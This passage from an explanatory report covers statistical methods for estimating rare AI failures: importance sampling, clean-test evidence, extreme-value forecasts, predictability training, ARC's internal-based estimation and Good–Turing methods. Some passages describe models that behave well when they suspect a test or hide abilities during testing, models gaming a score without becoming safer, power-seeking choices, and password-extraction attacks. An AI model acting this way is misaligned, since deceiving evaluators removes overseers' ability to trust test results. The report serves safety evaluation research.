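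The resulting rate applies to strings that RareTrap generates, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. For example, Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but on only 0.93% of those built from another model's vocabulary.

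The method also needs failures that come in degrees. A reply can be longer or shorter, but an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, and there may be no near misses to guide the search. The search can also miss a group of prompts that produce very long replies if all the prompts close to them produce short ones, because the intermediate stages would discard those nearby prompts. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings and found that the average results agreed, but they don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

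A company with stored conversations can sample from them instead of inventing a distribution. It can run a program that takes little compute over a month's log, give each conversation a suspicion score, and make the chance of selection rise with the score. This is importance sampling for prompts, and the company knows the weights because it set the chances itself. It should also set a minimum chance. If the minimum is 1 in 1,000, a failure selected at that chance counts as 1,000 failures, which adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimated rate for a month of ten million conversations. A minimum of 1 in 100 reduces that to 1 per 100,000, but the company then has to grade at least 100,000 conversations.

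A developer with access to the model's weights can sample both prompts and outputs by drawing prompts from the log, estimating each one's failure probability by importance sampling, and averaging the results using the prompts' own weights. A prompt can then contribute a probability of 1 in 10,000 even if no sampled output from the original model fails. This helps much more when many prompts each have a small chance of failing than when a few prompts account for most failures. In the invented example, the worst tenth of the class produces about half of all failures but makes up one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would contain none of these conversations 74% of the time, however precisely the developer measured each prompt.

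## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in a sample?

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 will miss it 99% of the time, but a product with a billion monthly conversations will produce about 100 cases a month. A tester who sees no failures can still work out how much that result proves. Testers can also extrapolate from inputs that came close to failing, study the model's internals, and estimate how many kinds of failure the sample missed.

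### How much a clean result proves

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Kaur instead asks how much the result should change someone's belief about which of two rates is correct. Suppose a model fails either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts would find no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a 44% chance. If the test instead finds one failure, the ratio is 1.54 and the chance rises to 61%.

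For rare failures, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test, but the reverse is true for common failures. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean test of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to produce about five.

The number of clean results needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. This table gives the number that would reduce the odds of the higher rate, compared with a rate half as high:

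| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the developer needs to reduce those odds a hundredfold. Comparing the higher rate with zero, instead of with half its value, only halves the numbers in the table.

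Kaur assumes, as a judgement about cost, that a benchmark can have at most 100,000 independent trials. Under that assumption, no clean benchmark can halve the odds for a failure rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, however varied its prompts are. With the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations that OpenAI audited, that threshold would fall to about 2 in a million if the grading were perfect.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, so finding no failures is weaker evidence of safety when prompts share a template. The prompts may also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this with a sample of ordinary use.

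### When an unsuccessful search is evidence of safety

A search can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark, but only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much when the candidate failure rates are 1 and 0.5 per 1,000.

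If the campaign also finds harm in 85% of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. If it succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models, its result is no evidence of whether a model is safe. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a search can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

A tester can measure the first success rate by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their tests catch them. The success rate on safe models is harder to measure, because someone has to establish by other means that a model is safe. A clean result would also be less informative than results on the reference model suggest if the tested model suppresses its abilities when it detects a test.

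### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues use per-prompt failure probabilities, which can be above zero even for prompts that got safe answers, to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a set of test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use, and estimate the failure probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
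3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as one that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest as one that about one in 100 reaches.
4. Extend the line to one prompt in *n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

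The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale.

In an invented example, the tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| One prompt in | Has a failure probability of at least | Score |
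|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 |
| 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 |
| 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 |

The score rises by 0.69 with each tenfold increase in rarity. The worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about a third of the time, although no prompt in the test failed much more than 1% of the time.

This is a forecast for the worst prompt, not a prevalence. If the same line held for all prompts, their average failure probability would be about 6 per 100,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers *n* prompts once each. In this example, that chance is about 6% for 1,000 prompts and over 99% for 100,000, so a small test would probably find no failures even though failures in use are almost certain.

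### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would answer with one particular sentence of harmful instructions. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities, without sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

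These forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The bell-curve method underestimated the value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 prompts, were off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the bell-curve method.

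Most of these tests used a single sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and checked for a key term. Forecasts of whether any prompt's failure probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

They also varied the background instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no test prompt made the bad choice the more likely one. On those questions, the advantage was smaller, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

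The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and those prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Extending the line to billions of real conversations works only if it stays straight much further out and users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

### Why forecasts can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into several parts, one of which makes the forecast too high in typical cases. The method treats the highest score among 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The mismatch is small for the tenth-highest score, which the method treats as one in 100 when the true average is about one in 105. The method therefore fits the same rise in scores into too short a range of rarity, which makes the fitted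 line too steep.

The straight line overestimates the risk if the highest scores level off as prompts get rarer, and underestimates it if they rise faster and faster. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in 100 million that makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, so the fitted line would not account for them, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about 100.

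*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, described over-prediction in its abstract as the safer direction for an error. They now argue that over-prediction isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of prompts and the shape of the model's risk. They also used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 open models they tested. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

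### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so the main version of the method uses only adjustments meant to lower a prompt's score. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, removing this safeguard improved the forecasts but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

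In the full version of the game, about 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts missed them about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained some. The training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training, compared with a factor of less than 6 for ordinary training against leaks. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets.

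Training might also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word fragment of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

The remedy requires examples of the rare prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds of prompt they had also used in training. It can't ensure accurate forecasts for kinds of attack nobody has thought of. It also doesn't improve the estimate for a model already in use unless the developer retrains it.

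### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without finding any input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, perhaps too rarely for any tester to see. If researchers could calculate the small probability of this mistake from the model's structure, they could distinguish this model from a harmless one that passes the same tests.

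Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowing the structure of a failure can help in estimating its probability. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ outputs to detect this, but measuring the conditions separately would take only about three million. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

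One approach describes the range of activity in a network's first layer, for instance with bell curves, then calculates the range in each later layer from the range in the layer before it. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it loses track of how values are related. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, computes the same answer again, and checks whether the two match. They always do, but the method treats them as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

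In early experiments at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), methods based on a model's internals did not beat importance sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that they did beat plain sampling and that the group has since turned to simpler networks. In May 2026, ARC published a method that outperforms sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It sometimes also came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times too low for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation.

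The method relies on the weights being random, so it doesn't yet work on trained networks. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC would consider matching sampling on that model a major breakthrough. The smallest language model in Schwarzer and Niekum's tests has 270 million parameters. Even a method that worked at that scale would give a probability for a specified range of inputs, so someone would still have to describe what users ask.

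### Good–Turing estimation

When a sample contains some failures, the number of kinds that appear only once can be used to estimate how likely unseen kinds are. If *n*₁ kinds appear exactly once in *N* random draws, the chance that the next draw is of a new kind is about *n*₁/*N*. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it in the Second World War to break the German navy's Enigma cipher.

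If we set aside one of the *N* draws, its kind is missing from the others only if that kind appears exactly once in the full sample. This is true of *n*₁ of the *N* draws, so the chance that a typical draw is of a new kind is about *n*₁/*N*.

Suppose a tester draws 50,000 conversations at random and finds 40 with a failure, at most one in each:

| Times the kind appeared | Kinds of failure | Conversations |
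|---|---|---|
| Once | 4 | 4 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Three or more | 3 | 32 |
| All | 9 | 40 |

The observed failure rate is 80 per 100,000. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 4/50,000, or 8 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 6 per 100,000. OpenAI's detection threshold, discussed earlier, limits how common any single missed kind could be. The estimate of 8 per 100,000 covers all the missed kinds together, but doesn't show how many there are or how serious they might be. For example, there could be 80 kinds that each occur once in a million conversations.

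The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a separate kind of failure. Splitting false claims about refunds by type of booking could create several more kinds that appear only once, which would raise the estimate, so the tester should freeze the categories along with the case definition. If the sample contains no failures, the formula gives zero, which adds no information to that result.

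### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers can avoid that last problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, treats each path an input takes through the code as a species. Even if no input has caused a crash, the tester can use the number of paths seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. An undiscovered bug would also be new, so this chance is an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input triggers such a bug. Language models have no obvious equivalent to these paths, because they perform largely the same operations whatever the input.

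The bound can be very loose. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which one run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. After 100 runs, 1,021 pieces have appeared only once, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Counting the runs that contain at least one of these pieces gives three in 100, or 3%. Similarly, a chatbot tester should count conversations when one conversation can contain several new failures.

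On eight real programs with randomly generated inputs, the corrected count's error in estimating the chance of reaching new code was about a fifth of the original's. But most new code contains no bug. In four programs with known bugs, the average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true residual risk for the original formula and 38 to 348 times for the corrected version.

### How an adaptive search upsets the estimate

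Good–Turing estimation assumes that every input is drawn from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by saving any input that reaches new code and altering it to make later inputs. Böhme (2023) gives the example of a program that crashes on the input "bad!". A fuzzer choosing four characters at random would need about four billion tries to find the crash. If it has already saved "bad?" and changes one character at random, it needs about 1,000 tries, because there are four characters to change and 256 possible replacements for each.

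An estimate of residual risk made before the fuzzer saved the input "bad?" could be correct then but about four million times too low afterwards. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for random inputs greatly understate the risk in adaptive searches, so an engineer who trusted them might stop testing far too early.

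Estimators designed for adaptive searches have not solved the problem. When Lee and Böhme tested three of them on the eight programs, one understated the chance of reaching new code by an average factor of about 2,600. The other two, which combine separate estimates for each saved input, overstated it by average factors of about 30 and 70.

Even a correct estimate applies only to the search that produced it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and search program are no better than the tester's. A red team's list of discoveries is limited in a similar way, because one successful prompt can lead to many new kinds of failure that had seemed out of reach. To estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a new kind of failure, a tester needs to count the kinds that appear exactly once in a random sample of ordinary conversations.
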